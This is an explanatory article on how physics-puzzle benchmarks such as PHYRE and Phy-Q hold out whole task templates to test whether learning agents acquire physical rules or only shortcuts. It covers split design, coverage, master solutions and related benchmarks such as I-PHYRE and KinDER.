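# Holding out task templates to test whether an agent learned a physical rule

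## Physics puzzles, templates and the two kinds of test

Researchers often use physics puzzles to test whether a computer program can reason about moving objects. Each puzzle is a small simulated scene, with balls, blocks and ramps at rest, and a goal such as getting one object to touch another. The program, called an agent, chooses an action, and the simulation then runs to show whether the action achieves the goal. Many agents learn from a large set of training puzzles, and researchers then score them on test puzzles they have not practised.

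An agent can score well because it learned some physics, such as that a ball rebounds from a wall, or because it learned which actions tend to work in scenes that look like the training scenes. To tell these apart with a held-out-template test, researchers sort puzzles by layout, train the agent on some layouts and test it on others that the same physics solves. Only knowledge of the physics should carry over to the new layouts. Two benchmarks (shared sets of test problems with fixed scoring) use this test: PHYRE, which Facebook AI Research released in 2019, and Phy-Q, which a group at the Australian National University released in 2021 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

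### The two puzzle worlds

Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues built a two-dimensional world for *PHYRE* (2019), with gravity, collisions and a little friction. It contains balls, bars, sticks and jars, some fixed in place and the rest free to fall and bump into each other. Every goal requires one object to touch another for at least three seconds. The agent acts only once, at the start, by adding one or two balls to the scene. Meta AI's *PHYRE* announcement gives an example with two cups at different heights, where whatever is in the higher cup has to end up in the lower one. The agent can solve this by adding a ball that rolls against the higher cup and knocks it over the edge.

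The puzzles come in two tiers. In PHYRE-B, the agent places one ball by choosing three numbers, two for its position and one for its radius. In PHYRE-2B, it chooses six numbers to place two balls, which usually have to work together. Bakhtin and colleagues tuned the puzzles so that an agent placing balls at random would need, on average, at most 10,000 attempts to solve a one-ball puzzle and at most 100,000 for a two-ball puzzle. The agent sees the scene as a coarse 256-by-256 picture, whose colours also show which objects must touch. After a failed attempt, the scene resets and the agent may try again, up to 100 times.

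*Phy-Q* (Xue, Pinto and colleagues, 2021) uses a research clone of the video game Angry Birds. The player shoots birds from a slingshot at green pigs, and passes a level by destroying every pig with the birds provided. Blocks of wood, ice and stone can slide, topple and break, but platforms can't. For each action, the agent chooses the slingshot's release point and, if the bird has a special power, when to trigger it in flight. Some levels supply several birds, so the agent can adjust a later shot based on the result of an earlier one, which is impossible in PHYRE because it allows only one action.

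The learning agents whose scores Xue and colleagues report had a smaller set of actions, 180 release angles with the slingshot always at full stretch. The code that Xue, Pinto and colleagues released also includes a trajectory planner. It computes two flight paths to a target that the bird can reach directly, and returns nothing for a target behind an obstacle. Aiming at a visible pig is therefore close to solved, but most levels hide the pig or block the way to it, so the hard part is deciding what else to hit.

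Researchers still use both games to test newer kinds of agent. In *DeepPHY*, for example, Xu, Bu and colleagues used PHYRE and Angry Birds to test models that read images and text. They first reduced the ball placements in PHYRE to 25 grid cells and five sizes.

### One rule, six layouts

In both benchmarks, a *task* is a single puzzle with a starting arrangement of objects and a goal. Designers draw each *template*, or puzzle design, and a program generates 100 tasks from it by shifting the objects within set limits. Phy-Q's generator also adds distracting objects where they won't affect the solution. PHYRE has 25 templates in each of its two tiers, for a total of 5,000 tasks, and Phy-Q has 75 templates, for a total of 7,500.

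Phy-Q also groups its templates into 15 *scenarios*, each with one *physical rule* that is meant to solve all its templates. A physical rule is a strategy stated in terms of how objects behave, without equations. In the rolling scenario, the rule is that circular objects can roll along a surface to a target. In structural analysis, it is to pick the spot that brings a structure down. In the bouncing scenario, for which Xue and colleagues wrote six templates, the rule is that an object can bounce off a surface to reach a target.

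| Bouncing template | What the bird bounces off | Where the pig is | Use in Phy-Q's held-out-template test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | A flat surface | On an inclined plane | Training |
| 6.2 | A lower surface, hit hard enough to send the bird upwards | Above that surface | Training |
| 6.3 | An inclined surface | In a pouch | Training |
| 6.4 | A flat surface | On a flat surface | Test |
| 6.5 | A lower surface, hit hard enough to send the bird upwards | Above that surface (a big pig) | Test |
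| 6.6 | An inclined surface | On an inclined plane | Test |

Suppose an agent trains on template 6.1 alone. The platform and the pig move only a little from task to task, and in most tasks a release angle of about 40 degrees happens to send the bird onto the platform and from there into the pig. The agent receives a reward of 1 for passing a level and 0 otherwise, whether or not it understands bouncing. It may therefore learn only to release at about 40 degrees, and slightly higher when the pig is farther away, which will work well on new tasks from template 6.1.

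In template 6.3, the agent has to bounce the bird off an inclined surface. In an idealized bounce, tilting the surface by 10 degrees turns the rebound by 20 degrees, so a bird released at the old angle would rebound in the wrong direction or miss the surface entirely. The agent's habit is a *special-purpose heuristic*, a way of choosing actions that works on the layouts seen in training but fails on others that the same rule would solve. An agent that had learned the rule would look for a surface from which a rebound could reach the pig, pick the point to hit, and only then find the release angle. It would follow the same procedure on every template, even though the angle would differ.

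The angles here are invented, but Bakhtin and colleagues had the same worry about the puzzles they designed for PHYRE. They did not want any template to have a "master solution", one action that solves nearly all of its tasks. They also conceded that tasks from the same template will almost inevitably share some solutions, because they share a design.

### Which puzzles to keep back

A *within-template test* holds out some tasks from each template. In Phy-Q, the agent trains on 80 of a template's 100 tasks and is tested on the other 20, and Xue and colleagues repeat this separately for all 75 templates. An agent with the 40-degree habit would pass this kind of test.

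A *held-out-template test* uses only templates the agent never trained on. For bouncing, the agent trains on tasks from templates 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3 and is tested on tasks from 6.4, 6.5 and 6.6. Phy-Q has one such test for each of its 15 scenarios. In both Phy-Q and PHYRE, learning agents do much worse on held-out-template tests than on within-template tests.

PHYRE calls the two tests "within-template" and "cross-template". Phy-Q says that the first measures "local generalization" and the second "broad generalization". The held-out-template test is also called "within scenario evaluation" in Phy-Q's supplement and "within capability" in a script in the released code. Both labels refer to the harder test, in which the scenario stays the same and the templates are new, although they sound like the easier one.

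PHYRE has no scenarios, so its held-out templates come from anywhere in the tier, and a test template may call for a rule that no training template needed. Phy-Q's test stays inside one scenario to prevent this. PHYRE's designers left out scenarios deliberately. The *Author Response for PHYRE*, a reply to the original paper's reviewers, explains that they drew up no list of reasoning skills beforehand because they expected open-ended design to produce more varied and harder puzzles. It adds that it is unclear whether any such list would fit the resulting puzzles.

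### Shortcut learning

The worry about heuristics is a special case of a problem found throughout machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. In their simplest demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network, a program that adjusts its internal weights to fit examples, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that kept this arrangement. When Geirhos and colleagues broke the arrangement, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to use the position of the shapes and ignore their appearance.

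At least three rules would have fitted the training pictures: going by the shape, going by the position, or counting the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also give the right answers on any test picture made in the same way, so testing on such pictures can't distinguish between them. The within-template test has the same weakness, because a single generator produces both the training tasks and the test tasks.

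An example from medicine is even closer to the template design. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied on how common pneumonia was at each one. Scans from other hospitals revealed the problem, which more scans from the same hospitals would not have done. Holding out a whole template works in the same way as holding out a whole hospital.

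Geirhos and colleagues doubt that more training data would rid an agent of its shortcut, since a large dataset usually contains the same accidental regularities as a small one. In the bouncing example, the 40-degree habit would work just as well after another 10,000 training tasks from template 6.1. They recommend a test whose data differ clearly from the training data, which has a well-defined intended solution, and on which current models struggle. Phy-Q meets the second condition better than PHYRE does, because its designers write down the intended rule for each scenario in advance.

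Animal psychologists had long used tests like this, teaching an animal one puzzle and then giving it a related one. Bakhtin and colleagues cite a study in which four species of non-human primates solved new physics puzzles but struggled to transfer what they had learned.

### Local, broad and extreme generalization

Phy-Q's terms "local" and "broad" come from a scale that Chollet (2019) proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* to describe how far a system's competence extends beyond the situations it has already encountered. The lowest level is no generalization at all. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible game is at this level, because no situation is new to it. The scale has three degrees of generalization above that.

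*Local generalization* is the ability to handle new examples from a known source after seeing many others from it. For example, a program that has studied many labelled photographs of cats and dogs can sort new ones. *Broad generalization* is the ability to handle a wide category of tasks without further human help, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. Chollet's example is a household robot that can enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. *Extreme generalization* is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before. In 2019, Chollet counted biological intelligence as its only example.

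A very simple method can achieve local generalization. Chollet describes a lookup table that stores situations, each with a suitable action. In a new situation, it uses the action stored for the most similar one. If the stored situations are dense enough, the table can "solve" any video game for which someone can generate unlimited training data. Adding entries improves its play but not its performance in situations unlike those in the table. An agent that passed a within-template test on template 6.1 might be doing little more than matching new situations to similar old ones.

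So the name "local generalization" suits the within-template test well. Chollet also uses it for tests on unseen game levels when the levels come from a known generator. "Broad generalization" fits less well. In Phy-Q it means success on unseen templates of a scenario after training on other templates of that scenario, which is much narrower than what Chollet meant. He had in mind abilities on the scale of driving or housework, in situations that neither the system nor its developers had met. Phy-Q's held-out bouncing test only adds three layouts in the same game, with the same slingshot, and the agents' developers can look up all six templates.

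## Writing templates that one physical rule solves

The held-out-template test assumes that one physical rule solves both the templates an agent trains on and those it is later tested on. The puzzle designers must ensure this. Phy-Q relied on its designers' judgement and on constraints they wrote separately for each template. PHYRE does not guarantee a shared rule, but it used automatic checks that catch faults a human designer can easily miss.

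### From a rule to a template

Nine of Phy-Q's 15 scenarios come from research on infants. According to Xue and colleagues, children learn early about rolling, falling, sliding and bouncing, and later about relative weight, height and width, differences in shape, and the stability of structures. Four more scenarios come from difficulties robots face in physical environments: clearing a path, acting at the right time, manoeuvring an object, and choosing "non-greedy" actions, which gain less now and more later. In the remaining two, single force and multiple forces, the player just hits the pig once or several times.

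In the published papers, at least, the groups came before the rules. *Hi-Phy* (Xue, Pinto and colleagues, 2021), a forerunner of Phy-Q, sorted 65 templates into almost the same 15 groups. It called each group a "capability", such as "understanding rolling", and arranged the capabilities in three levels of difficulty. Phy-Q dropped the levels, increased the number of templates to 75 and gave each group a rule.

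Existing programs could generate Angry Birds levels, but none built a level around a physical rule, so Xue and colleagues drew all the templates by hand. The adequate timing scenario has two templates, manoeuvring has eight, and the others have four to six each.

The relative-height scenario shows how a rule becomes a set of puzzles. Its rule is that the player has to move objects of the correct height to reach a target. Xue and colleagues wrote four templates for it:

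| Template | What the player has to do | Which block is the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | Topple a square block off a taller block and onto the pig | The taller |
| 8.2 | Bounce the bird into a block so that it starts a domino effect | The tallest |
| 8.3 | Shoot a block directly so that it starts a domino effect | The tallest |
| 8.4 | Topple a square block off a shorter block so that it falls on the pig | The shorter |

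In template 8.4, two rectangular blocks of different heights each carry a square block, and the pig sits below a gap. The player has to hit the square on the shorter block, because it can fall through the gap. The taller block gets in the way of the other square.

The generator makes tasks by changing this drawing, and some changes could spoil the puzzle. If a platform moved too far, the bird might be able to hit the pig directly, and the heights would no longer matter. Xue and colleagues therefore gave every template its own constraints, which specify which objects the bird must and must not be able to reach directly, and where objects may stand. For template 8.4, sensible constraints would keep the pig out of direct reach, both stacks within reach, and distracting objects away from the gap.

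The designers worked out these constraints themselves and hard-coded them, rather than having a program derive them from the rule. Xue and colleagues ask anyone who draws a new template in their level editor to work out its constraints too and add them to the generator's script. If a designer overlooks a way of reaching the pig, many of the 100 tasks will allow it.

### Separating the plan from the aim

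A player can understand a puzzle and still fail because the shot misses. Xue and colleagues compare this to snooker, where a player plans the path of the cue ball and then has to strike it accurately enough for it to follow that path. They call the second skill *dexterity*, and they wanted Phy-Q to require as little of it as possible, so that a failure would indicate a bad plan. They think PHYRE requires a lot of dexterity, because a player who knows what to do may still need several attempts to place the ball well enough.

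They lowered the demand by designing each template so that the player only has to hit a particular object and the exact point of impact matters little. They also supplied the trajectory planner to handle the flight path.

Xue and colleagues tested 20 volunteers, roughly 18 to 35 years old, who were not experienced Angry Birds players. Each volunteer played two tasks from every scenario, except for manoeuvring, where they played four. They had up to five attempts at each task, and the game showed them the path the bird would take. They solved almost all the tasks, averaging 1.86 attempts and about 24 seconds of thinking per task. Xue and colleagues conclude that the tasks need little dexterity and that most of the effort goes into finding the strategy.

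The figures are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it. If a player who understands the rule can pass on the first attempt, as Xue and colleagues intended, then an average of 1.86 attempts means people often chose the wrong plan or missed. The released play data don't show which, because they include the number of attempts and the thinking time for each task but not where the player aimed.

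Differences between scenarios give some indication of why people failed. People needed the most attempts on non-greedy actions, and they thought longer there than in any other scenario except adequate timing. This suggests that they had trouble planning. They failed to finish within five attempts most often on relative weight, although they thought for only an average time. Xue and colleagues suspect that some acted on a wrong first impression. Adequate timing is harder to interpret. It had the second-lowest average pass rate, but its puzzles require a second shot within a short window, so some failures could be due to shooting too slowly.

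The learning agents got less help than the people did. They choose release angles directly, so they have to learn which angle hits which object as well as which object to hit. They also always stretch the slingshot fully, but the intended solutions to templates 1.3 and 2.3 use a specific stretch. Unless that is full stretch, a learning agent can't carry out those solutions even if it has worked them out.

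### PHYRE's automatic checks

In PHYRE, a task belongs to a tier only if the actions allowed in that tier can solve it. Bakhtin and colleagues used a statistical test to check this, because 5,000 tasks were too many to solve by hand and the possible ball placements form a continuous range, so a program can't try them all.

It first defines a *stable solution* as an action that solves the task and still solves it after each of eight half-pixel shifts. This excludes flukes, such as a ball balancing on the corner of a bar.

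Next, let *s* be the probability that a random valid action is a stable solution to a given task. A task with no stable solution has *s* = 0, but random sampling can't establish that *s* is exactly zero, since the next action might always be the one that works. Bakhtin and colleagues instead chose a small threshold, *p*₀, and had a program sample random actions until it could reject one of two hypotheses:

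- *s* ≤ *p*₀. If the program rejects this, the task counts as solvable.
- *s* ≥ 2*p*₀. If the program rejects this, the task counts as unsolvable.

They set *p*₀ at 1 in 100,000 for one-ball puzzles and 1 in 1,000,000 for two-ball puzzles, to match their own sense of "solvable". If *s* were 2 in 100,000 for a one-ball task, the chance that 150,000 sampled actions would all fail is (1 − 0.00002)^150,000, or about 5%. So after roughly 150,000 failures with no success, the program can reject the second hypothesis at the usual 5% level and discard the task.

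A puzzle counts as "solvable" in this test if blind search would find a robust solution reasonably often. A puzzle with one ingenious but very precise solution would therefore fail, while a puzzle would pass easily if many placements solved it, even silly ones. The test does not check which physics a solution uses.

Bakhtin and colleagues used the same test to separate the tiers. They required that a single ball solve fewer than half of the tasks in each two-ball template. This limit is fairly loose, since as many as 49 tasks in a template of 100 might need only one ball.

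### Looking for master solutions

A template can pass all of these checks even if one master solution, such as dropping a large ball at the top centre of the scene, solves 97 of its 100 tasks. An agent that memorized this placement could solve those 97 tasks without looking at the scene.

Bakhtin and colleagues looked for master solutions by sampling a million random actions and counting how many of a template's tasks each action solved. They drew a histogram for each template, with the number of tasks solved along the bottom and the number of actions up the side. In a good template, the actions cluster at the left because each solves only a few tasks. Any bar at the far right, however short, means that at least one action solves most of the template's tasks. The two-ball templates generally required more varied solutions than the one-ball templates. Bakhtin and colleagues set no maximum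 number of tasks that one action may solve, so readers have to judge from the histograms how serious the problem is.

Master solutions also undermine the held-out-template test, though less obviously. An agent that finds one during training collects nearly all the reward, so it has no incentive to learn any physics and will probably fail on unseen templates. That failure would show that the training puzzles were too easy to solve without the rule, but it wouldn't show whether the agent could have learned the rule from better puzzles.

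Xue and colleagues describe no such count for Phy-Q, but one would be easy to make. With only 180 release angles, trying every angle once on all 7,500 tasks takes 1.35 million shots, and the game can run at up to 50 times normal speed. (Levels with several birds would need more shots, because the angles would have to be tried in combination.) The count could also cover all the templates in a scenario. If one angle passed many tasks in several bouncing templates, that would be a warning that an agent might succeed on new layouts just by repeating it.

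Even a complete count of this kind would find only fixed actions. In the relative-height scenario, a player who always aims at the tallest block chooses the right block in three of the four templates, but the count would miss this strategy because the angle is different in every task.

### How broad a rule can be

The habit fails on template 8.4, where the shorter block is the right one. The official rule covers all four templates because it refers to the "correct" height without specifying it. Seven of Phy-Q's 15 rules use "correct" this way. They name the property that matters or the kind of choice to make, and the player has to work out the rest.

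Rolling is one of the more narrowly defined rules. Its six templates differ in whether the surface is flat or a ramp and whether the player rolls a circular block or the bird itself. In any of them, someone who knows the rule can find the round object and the surface that leads to the pig, and know roughly what to do.

The rule for structural analysis, to pick the spot that brings a structure down, is much looser. Xue and colleagues describe each of the six rolling templates separately, but they give one description for all six structural templates, which amounts to hitting the right place for the given structure. In template 12.3, the player has to find the structure's weak point, because a shot anywhere else won't destroy both pigs with one bird. The rule includes no method for finding that point, which is the whole difficulty. One structure might fall when it loses a support and another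 when something pushes it sideways, so two such templates would share a goal more than a physical rule.

The non-greedy scenario has a different weakness, which is that in all five of its templates the player has to deal with one pig first and then with two. Its rule is to take actions in the correct order, given their physical consequences. In template 11.5, for example, one pig sits inside a basket and two more rest on a circular block above it. If the player shoots the pair first, the block rolls down and seals the basket, so the player has to start with the single pig. The other templates use different obstacles, such as a tunnel or a larger pig that takes two birds to kill.

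Xue and colleagues define the greedy action in this scenario as the one that kills more pigs, and doing it first is always wrong. An agent could therefore get the order right in every template by counting the pigs and shooting the smaller group first. It would still have to hit the pigs, but it wouldn't need to foresee that a block will roll or a path will close. Adding templates that fit the same definition wouldn't remove this shortcut. The scenario would also need some templates in which shooting the larger group first is correct, so that an agent can work out the order only from the physics.

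These examples involve two claims, that the rule is enough to solve every template in its scenario and that little else is. Xue and colleagues are inconsistent about the second. They write in their paper that circular objects "have to be" rolled to the target, but on their code page they write that the objects "can be" rolled there. The test needs the stronger version, because an agent that passes in some other way hasn't shown that it knows the rule.

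### Checking that the templates share a rule

Some of Phy-Q's own designers later criticized this way of sorting puzzles. Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Based Task Generation through Causal Sequence of Physical Interactions*, object that existing benchmarks don't justify why a task belongs to its class. They replace the one-line rule with a sequence of events that has to happen, plus a list of events that must not. Their rolling scenario reads roughly as follows:

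1. The bird hits a block that can roll, from the left.
2. The block rolls to the right along a surface.
3. The block hits the pig from the left.
4. The pig is destroyed.

A definition can require that the bird cannot hit the pig directly and that the block does not fall on the way. A program uses the definition to work out where the objects have to stand relative to each other. It then finds positions that fit, adjusts them by running the game, and adds distracting objects. Finally, it fires the intended shot to confirm that the task works.

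A rule written out this way is narrower than it sounds in a sentence. The rolling sequence excludes Phy-Q's templates 3.1 and 3.4, in which the bird itself rolls. In the bouncing sequence, the bird rebounds downwards off an inclined surface, which excludes the four Phy-Q bouncing templates that use a flat surface or an upward bounce. Whether the six bouncing templates share one rule or need several depends on how finely one describes a bounce. The notation makes that choice explicit, but it can't determine how finely an agent should distinguish bounces.

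The notation also has limits, and the method works best on the scenarios that were least in doubt. Gamage and colleagues define 16 scenarios, all built from direct hits, rolling, falling, sliding and bouncing. None covers structural analysis or non-greedy actions, and their list of interactions has no term for making a structure unstable.

The main advantage of this approach is that it makes it possible to measure both how often the intended shot solves a task and how often other shots do. Gamage and colleagues generated 480 tasks, 30 for each scenario, and skipped the final check to see how often the intended shot worked without it. It worked in every task with two interactions, in 91% of those with four (the group that includes rolling and bouncing) and in 82% of those with eight. They then had a simple program shoot at every movable block except the intended one. These shots succeeded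 12% of the time in tasks with two interactions, 8% in those with four and 3% in those with eight.

Those last figures are averages over shots, so they understate how many tasks can be solved without the rule. If a task has four other blocks and hitting one of them destroys the pig, the task contributes 25% to the average, even though an agent could pass it every time without the rule. The program also never tried bouncing the bird off a platform, or hitting the intended block in a way that set off a different chain of events.

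One could test directly whether a rule is sufficient by writing it as a program, with no code for individual templates, and running it on the whole scenario. Two existing agents, Datalab and Eagle's Wing, come close to this for rolling. They have a built-in rule for rolling round objects, and their developers wrote them for an Angry Birds competition without seeing Phy-Q's tasks. Xue and colleagues found that these two had the highest pass rates of any agent on the held-out rolling templates. For structural analysis, the programmer would first have to invent the real rule, a method for finding weak points.

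Experiments on people could also be used to test a scenario. In *Abstract strategy learning underlies flexible transfer in physical problem solving*, Allen, Smith and colleagues gave participants sets of related physical problems in three experiments. The participants learned particular strategies, such as catapulting or supporting an object, rather than just getting better at predicting physics in general. They carried a strategy over to a new problem only when its preconditions held. Researchers could therefore let people practise on some of a scenario's templates and measure whether they then solve the others faster than people who practised on a different scenario. Phy-Q's human data can't be used for this test, because Xue and colleagues measured only how well people did on a few tasks from each scenario.

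The results might even favour a loose rule. Allen and colleagues identified destabilizing an object as one strategy, which is close to what Phy-Q calls structural analysis. People may think of something as one idea even if a programmer would have to split it into several.

Liu, Mao and colleagues found in *Flexible Physical Problem Solving with Strategy Acquisition and Composition* that people also combine strategies when playing a similar puzzle game. This complicates assigning a single rule to each template. In Phy-Q's template 8.2, the player has to bounce the bird off something to reach the tallest block, so an agent that understood heights but not bouncing would still fail.

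## Dividing templates into training and test sets

Xue and colleagues describe Phy-Q as nested sets. A scenario *S*, such as bouncing, is a set of tasks partitioned into templates *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, so every task belongs to exactly one template. The bouncing scenario has six templates (*n* = 6) and 600 tasks. A within-template test splits the tasks inside one template into training and test sets, while a held-out-template test trains the agent on some templates and tests it on the others.

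In PHYRE, which has no scenarios, the largest set is the tier, with 2,500 tasks.

### Splitting the tasks inside a template

In Phy-Q's within-template test, each agent trains on the first 80 tasks listed for a template and plays each of the last 20 once. Xue and colleagues average the pass rates over all the templates. The test covers 1,500 tasks in all, but each agent sees tasks from only one template.

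In PHYRE's version, a single agent trains on some tasks from each of the 25 templates in a tier and is tested on the remaining tasks from each template. It therefore has to work out from the picture which template a task comes from. The simplest learning agent that Bakhtin and colleagues tried can't do this, because it only memorizes a ranked list of ball placements. They told it which template each test task came from so that it could use a separate ranking for each one.

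### PHYRE's ten folds

PHYRE's cross-template test works as follows:

1. Take all 25 templates in a tier, whatever strategy they call for.
2. Divide their tasks into a training set, a validation set and a test set, with no test task from a template used for training.
3. Train the agent with various settings, such as different learning rates, and use the validation set to choose among them.
4. Retrain the agent with the chosen settings on the training and validation sets together, and run it on the test set.
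5. Repeat this for 10 fixed divisions of the tasks, called *folds*, and average the scores.

The validation set lets developers adjust an agent without looking at its test results. The folds are the same for everyone, so two research groups can compare their agents on identical tasks. Bakhtin and colleagues don't state how many of the 25 templates each fold holds out for testing, but the number can be found in the splits they released. If each of the ten folds holds out three or more, some test sets must overlap, because ten separate sets of three would need 30 templates.

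The choice of held-out templates makes a large difference to the score, even for an agent that learns nothing. PHYRE's score, AUCCESS, runs from 0 to 100 and is a weighted average of the share of tasks solved within 1 to 100 attempts, with more weight given to early solutions. An agent that places single balls at random scored between 3.8 and 22.5 on the ten cross-template folds, but between 12.8 and 14.3 on the ten within-template folds, where every template contributes test tasks. This agent has no training, so the wide cross-template range must come from some folds holding out easier templates than others. A researcher who reported only one cross-template fold could make the same agent look much better or worse.

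### Phy-Q's split

Phy-Q runs its held-out-template test one scenario at a time, with a separate agent for each. Xue and colleagues fixed in advance which templates are for training and which are for testing. These are some rows of their table:

| Scenario | Training templates | Test templates |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling | 3.1 to 3.3 | 3.4 to 3.6 |
| Relative weight | 7.1 to 7.3 | 7.4, 7.5 |
| Relative height | 8.1, 8.2 | 8.3, 8.4 |
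| Adequate timing | 14.1 | 14.2 |
| Manoeuvring | 15.1 to 15.4 | 15.5 to 15.8 |
| All 15 scenarios | 41 templates | 34 templates |

In every scenario, Xue and colleagues use the lower-numbered templates for training and the higher-numbered ones for testing. They don't explain this choice, and they don't describe any folds or a validation set.

Phy-Q reports results for only one division of its templates, but there are 20 ways to choose three of the six bouncing templates for training, and six ways to choose two of the four relative-height templates. PHYRE's results suggest that the choice could matter a good deal, especially in a scenario with only one or two test templates. Phy-Q's results don't show how much its scores would change under another division.

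### Coverage

The advantage of splitting inside a scenario is *coverage*, which means that every rule a test template requires is also required by at least one training template.

Xue and colleagues object that PHYRE's cross-template test doesn't guarantee that the training puzzles teach what the test puzzles require. If the only puzzles in which a ball has to tip over a jar are in the test set, an agent may have learned everything the training puzzles could teach about rolling and blocking and still not know that tipping a jar is useful. Its low score would then result from the split, and would be a poor measure of how well the agent learns physical rules.

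An agent could solve tasks from a new PHYRE template without having used the required strategy before because, as Bakhtin and colleagues point out, all PHYRE tasks share the same underlying physics. Balls fall and collide in the same way in every template, so an agent with a good enough model of their motion could predict the result of each possible placement and choose one that works.

"PHYRE: A New Benchmark for Physical Reasoning" reports an experiment with an imaginary "optimal" agent, which chose from a list of random placements for each task with full knowledge of their outcomes. With fewer than 100,000 placements on the list, it could solve every one-ball task and 95% of the two-ball tasks. An agent with a perfect internal model of PHYRE could do the same by plain search, whichever templates it had trained on.

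A learned model won't be perfect, and Bakhtin and colleagues expected that it would be difficult to train a neural network to mimic the simulator exactly. Its errors would probably be worst for the kinds of contact that are rare or missing in the training templates. If no training template contains a jar, the agent has had no chance to learn how jars tip. So coverage still matters for an agent that learns a model of motion, but the training templates then have to cover the ways objects can interact, which many different strategies share. Good predictions may not be enough either. Xue and colleagues cite a study by Girdhar and colleagues in which more accurate predictions of motion did not necessarily make an agent better at choosing actions.

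The two sides mean different things by learning physics. For Bakhtin and colleagues, it means learning how objects move, so an agent that has done this should cope with any template in the tier. By that standard, a low cross-template score is a failure. For Xue and colleagues, it means learning a strategy such as bouncing, and an agent can't fairly be expected to transfer a strategy it never had a reason to learn. I-PHYRE, KinDER and the other benchmarks below also require a choice about which kind of learning to test, though their papers rarely discuss it.

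PHYRE's published scores are weak evidence that some splits prepare an agent better than others. The random agent scored 12.4 on each of two one-ball folds, so their held-out templates were about equally hard to solve by luck. A neural network trained to predict which placements succeed scored 31.0 on one fold and 43.9 on the other. Better coverage in the second fold could explain the gap, but so could differences in how hard the templates are to learn, or variation between training runs. To find out, someone would have to label each PHYRE template with the strategies that solve it and check whether agents do worse on templates whose strategies are missing from training.

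Phy-Q assigns each scenario one physical rule. By that measure, the training templates cover every rule in the test templates, but some templates need more than the assigned rule. In the relative-weight scenario, the solutions to the three training templates involve making a block fall or roll, while test template 7.5 requires the agent to slide a block so that it falls onto the pig. Phy-Q lists sliding as a separate rule with its own scenario, but the agent that takes the relative-weight test hasn't trained on that scenario.

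In the relative-height scenario, always aiming at the tallest block works in both training templates and fails only in test template 8.4. An agent that fails 8.4 may therefore have learned exactly what its training tasks rewarded.

The split for the Manoeuvring scenario avoids this kind of problem by giving each of the four birds one training template and one test template. The birds have different powers: one accelerates, one splits into three, one drops an egg and one explodes. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight templates for training, and only 16 include every bird. Most of the others would still cover the official rule, which only requires the player to guide objects carefully. But the agent might have to use the exploding bird in the test without ever having seen it explode.

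Splitting templates within a scenario also leaves untested whether an agent can choose the right rule. An agent trained and tested only on bouncing never has to decide whether bouncing is the right approach. Human players have to decide this on every new level, and so does an agent in PHYRE's cross-template test. A harder test with the same coverage would train one agent on all 41 of Phy-Q's training templates, then test it on all 34 test templates. The agent would have to recognize which rule each new layout requires as well as apply it.

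### Holding out combinations and whole scenarios

Templates aren't the only thing a researcher can hold out. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *I-PHYRE*, hold out games that differ from the training games in a named way. In their puzzles, the player removes grey blocks one at a time, at the right moments, so that every red ball drops into a hole. They designed 40 games and sorted them into four groups:

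- The *basic* games each feature a simple idea, such as a seesaw, a spring or a pendulum. Agents train only on these.
- The *noisy* games are basic games with extra grey blocks that the player can ignore.
- The *compositional* games chain two basic games together or merge two of their ideas.
- The *multi-ball* games have at least two balls, so the player has to follow several events at once.

This makes a low score easier to interpret than in PHYRE. An agent that does well on basic games and badly on noisy ones probably relies on irrelevant details of the scene. The noisy group is close to a within-template test, since Phy-Q also adds distracting objects to the tasks in a template. The compositional group is more demanding than Phy-Q's held-out templates because the agent has to combine ideas it learned separately. The group has coverage, since all the ideas appear in training, but the combinations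 are new.

Li and colleagues' agents did best on the noisy games, where their scores correlated with their scores on the basic games. This correlation was weaker in the other two groups. Forty-six people also played all 40 games, with up to five attempts at each. They solved 92% of the basic games, 90% of the noisy ones and 83% in each of the other groups. Those last two groups were only somewhat harder for people, which makes it less likely that the agents failed there just because the games are nearly impossible. The multi-ball group is the hardest to interpret, because it requires tighter timing as well as attention to more objects. An agent could understand what has to happen and still remove a block too late.

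A researcher can also hold out a whole scenario. Physion, a video benchmark that Bear and colleagues released in 2021, tests whether programs can predict physical events in eight scenarios, so a researcher could train a program on seven and test it on the eighth. Phy-Q's 15 scenarios would allow the same kind of split. Xue and colleagues write that their puzzles can also measure extreme generalization, the highest level on Chollet's scale, but they leave this to others. Holding out whole scenarios would be a natural way to try measuring it.

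This kind of split deliberately leaves some of the tested strategies out of training. An agent that has never seen a puzzle that needs bouncing can't be repeating a learned bouncing strategy when it solves one. It must have worked the strategy out from more general knowledge of motion, or found another way to reach the pig. The split is therefore a good way to test whether shared physics is enough to solve new kinds of puzzle, but it reveals little about whether an agent can transfer a strategy it has already learned.

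### KinDER and IMBench

Two robotics benchmarks from 2026 are also meant to measure physical reasoning, but their main tests hold out particular arrangements of a puzzle rather than whole puzzle designs.

*KinDER* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides 25 simulated environments, in which a robot might have to press a distant button with a stick or pack objects onto a crowded shelf. Each environment resembles a template, because a program can generate endless variations of it. In the main experiments, the learning agents are trained and tested in the same environments. Huang and colleagues don't say whether they used different random seeds for training and testing, but with so many possible variations, an exact repeat would be unlikely unless the seeds were the same.

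They acknowledge that an agent could simply memorize the solution to a single task, and that even generated variations of a task can't fully capture physical reasoning. They ran one test that goes further, in which the robot has to put a block on a surface that other objects may obstruct. Two agents were trained with one obstacle and then tested with none, two or three. The agent trained only on demonstrations of the task succeeded 33% of the time with one obstacle and 26% with three. The other, a pretrained robot model that was also trained on these demonstrations, went from 50% to 40%. The goal and the robot stayed the same, so this test is closer to I-PHYRE's noisy games than to a new template.

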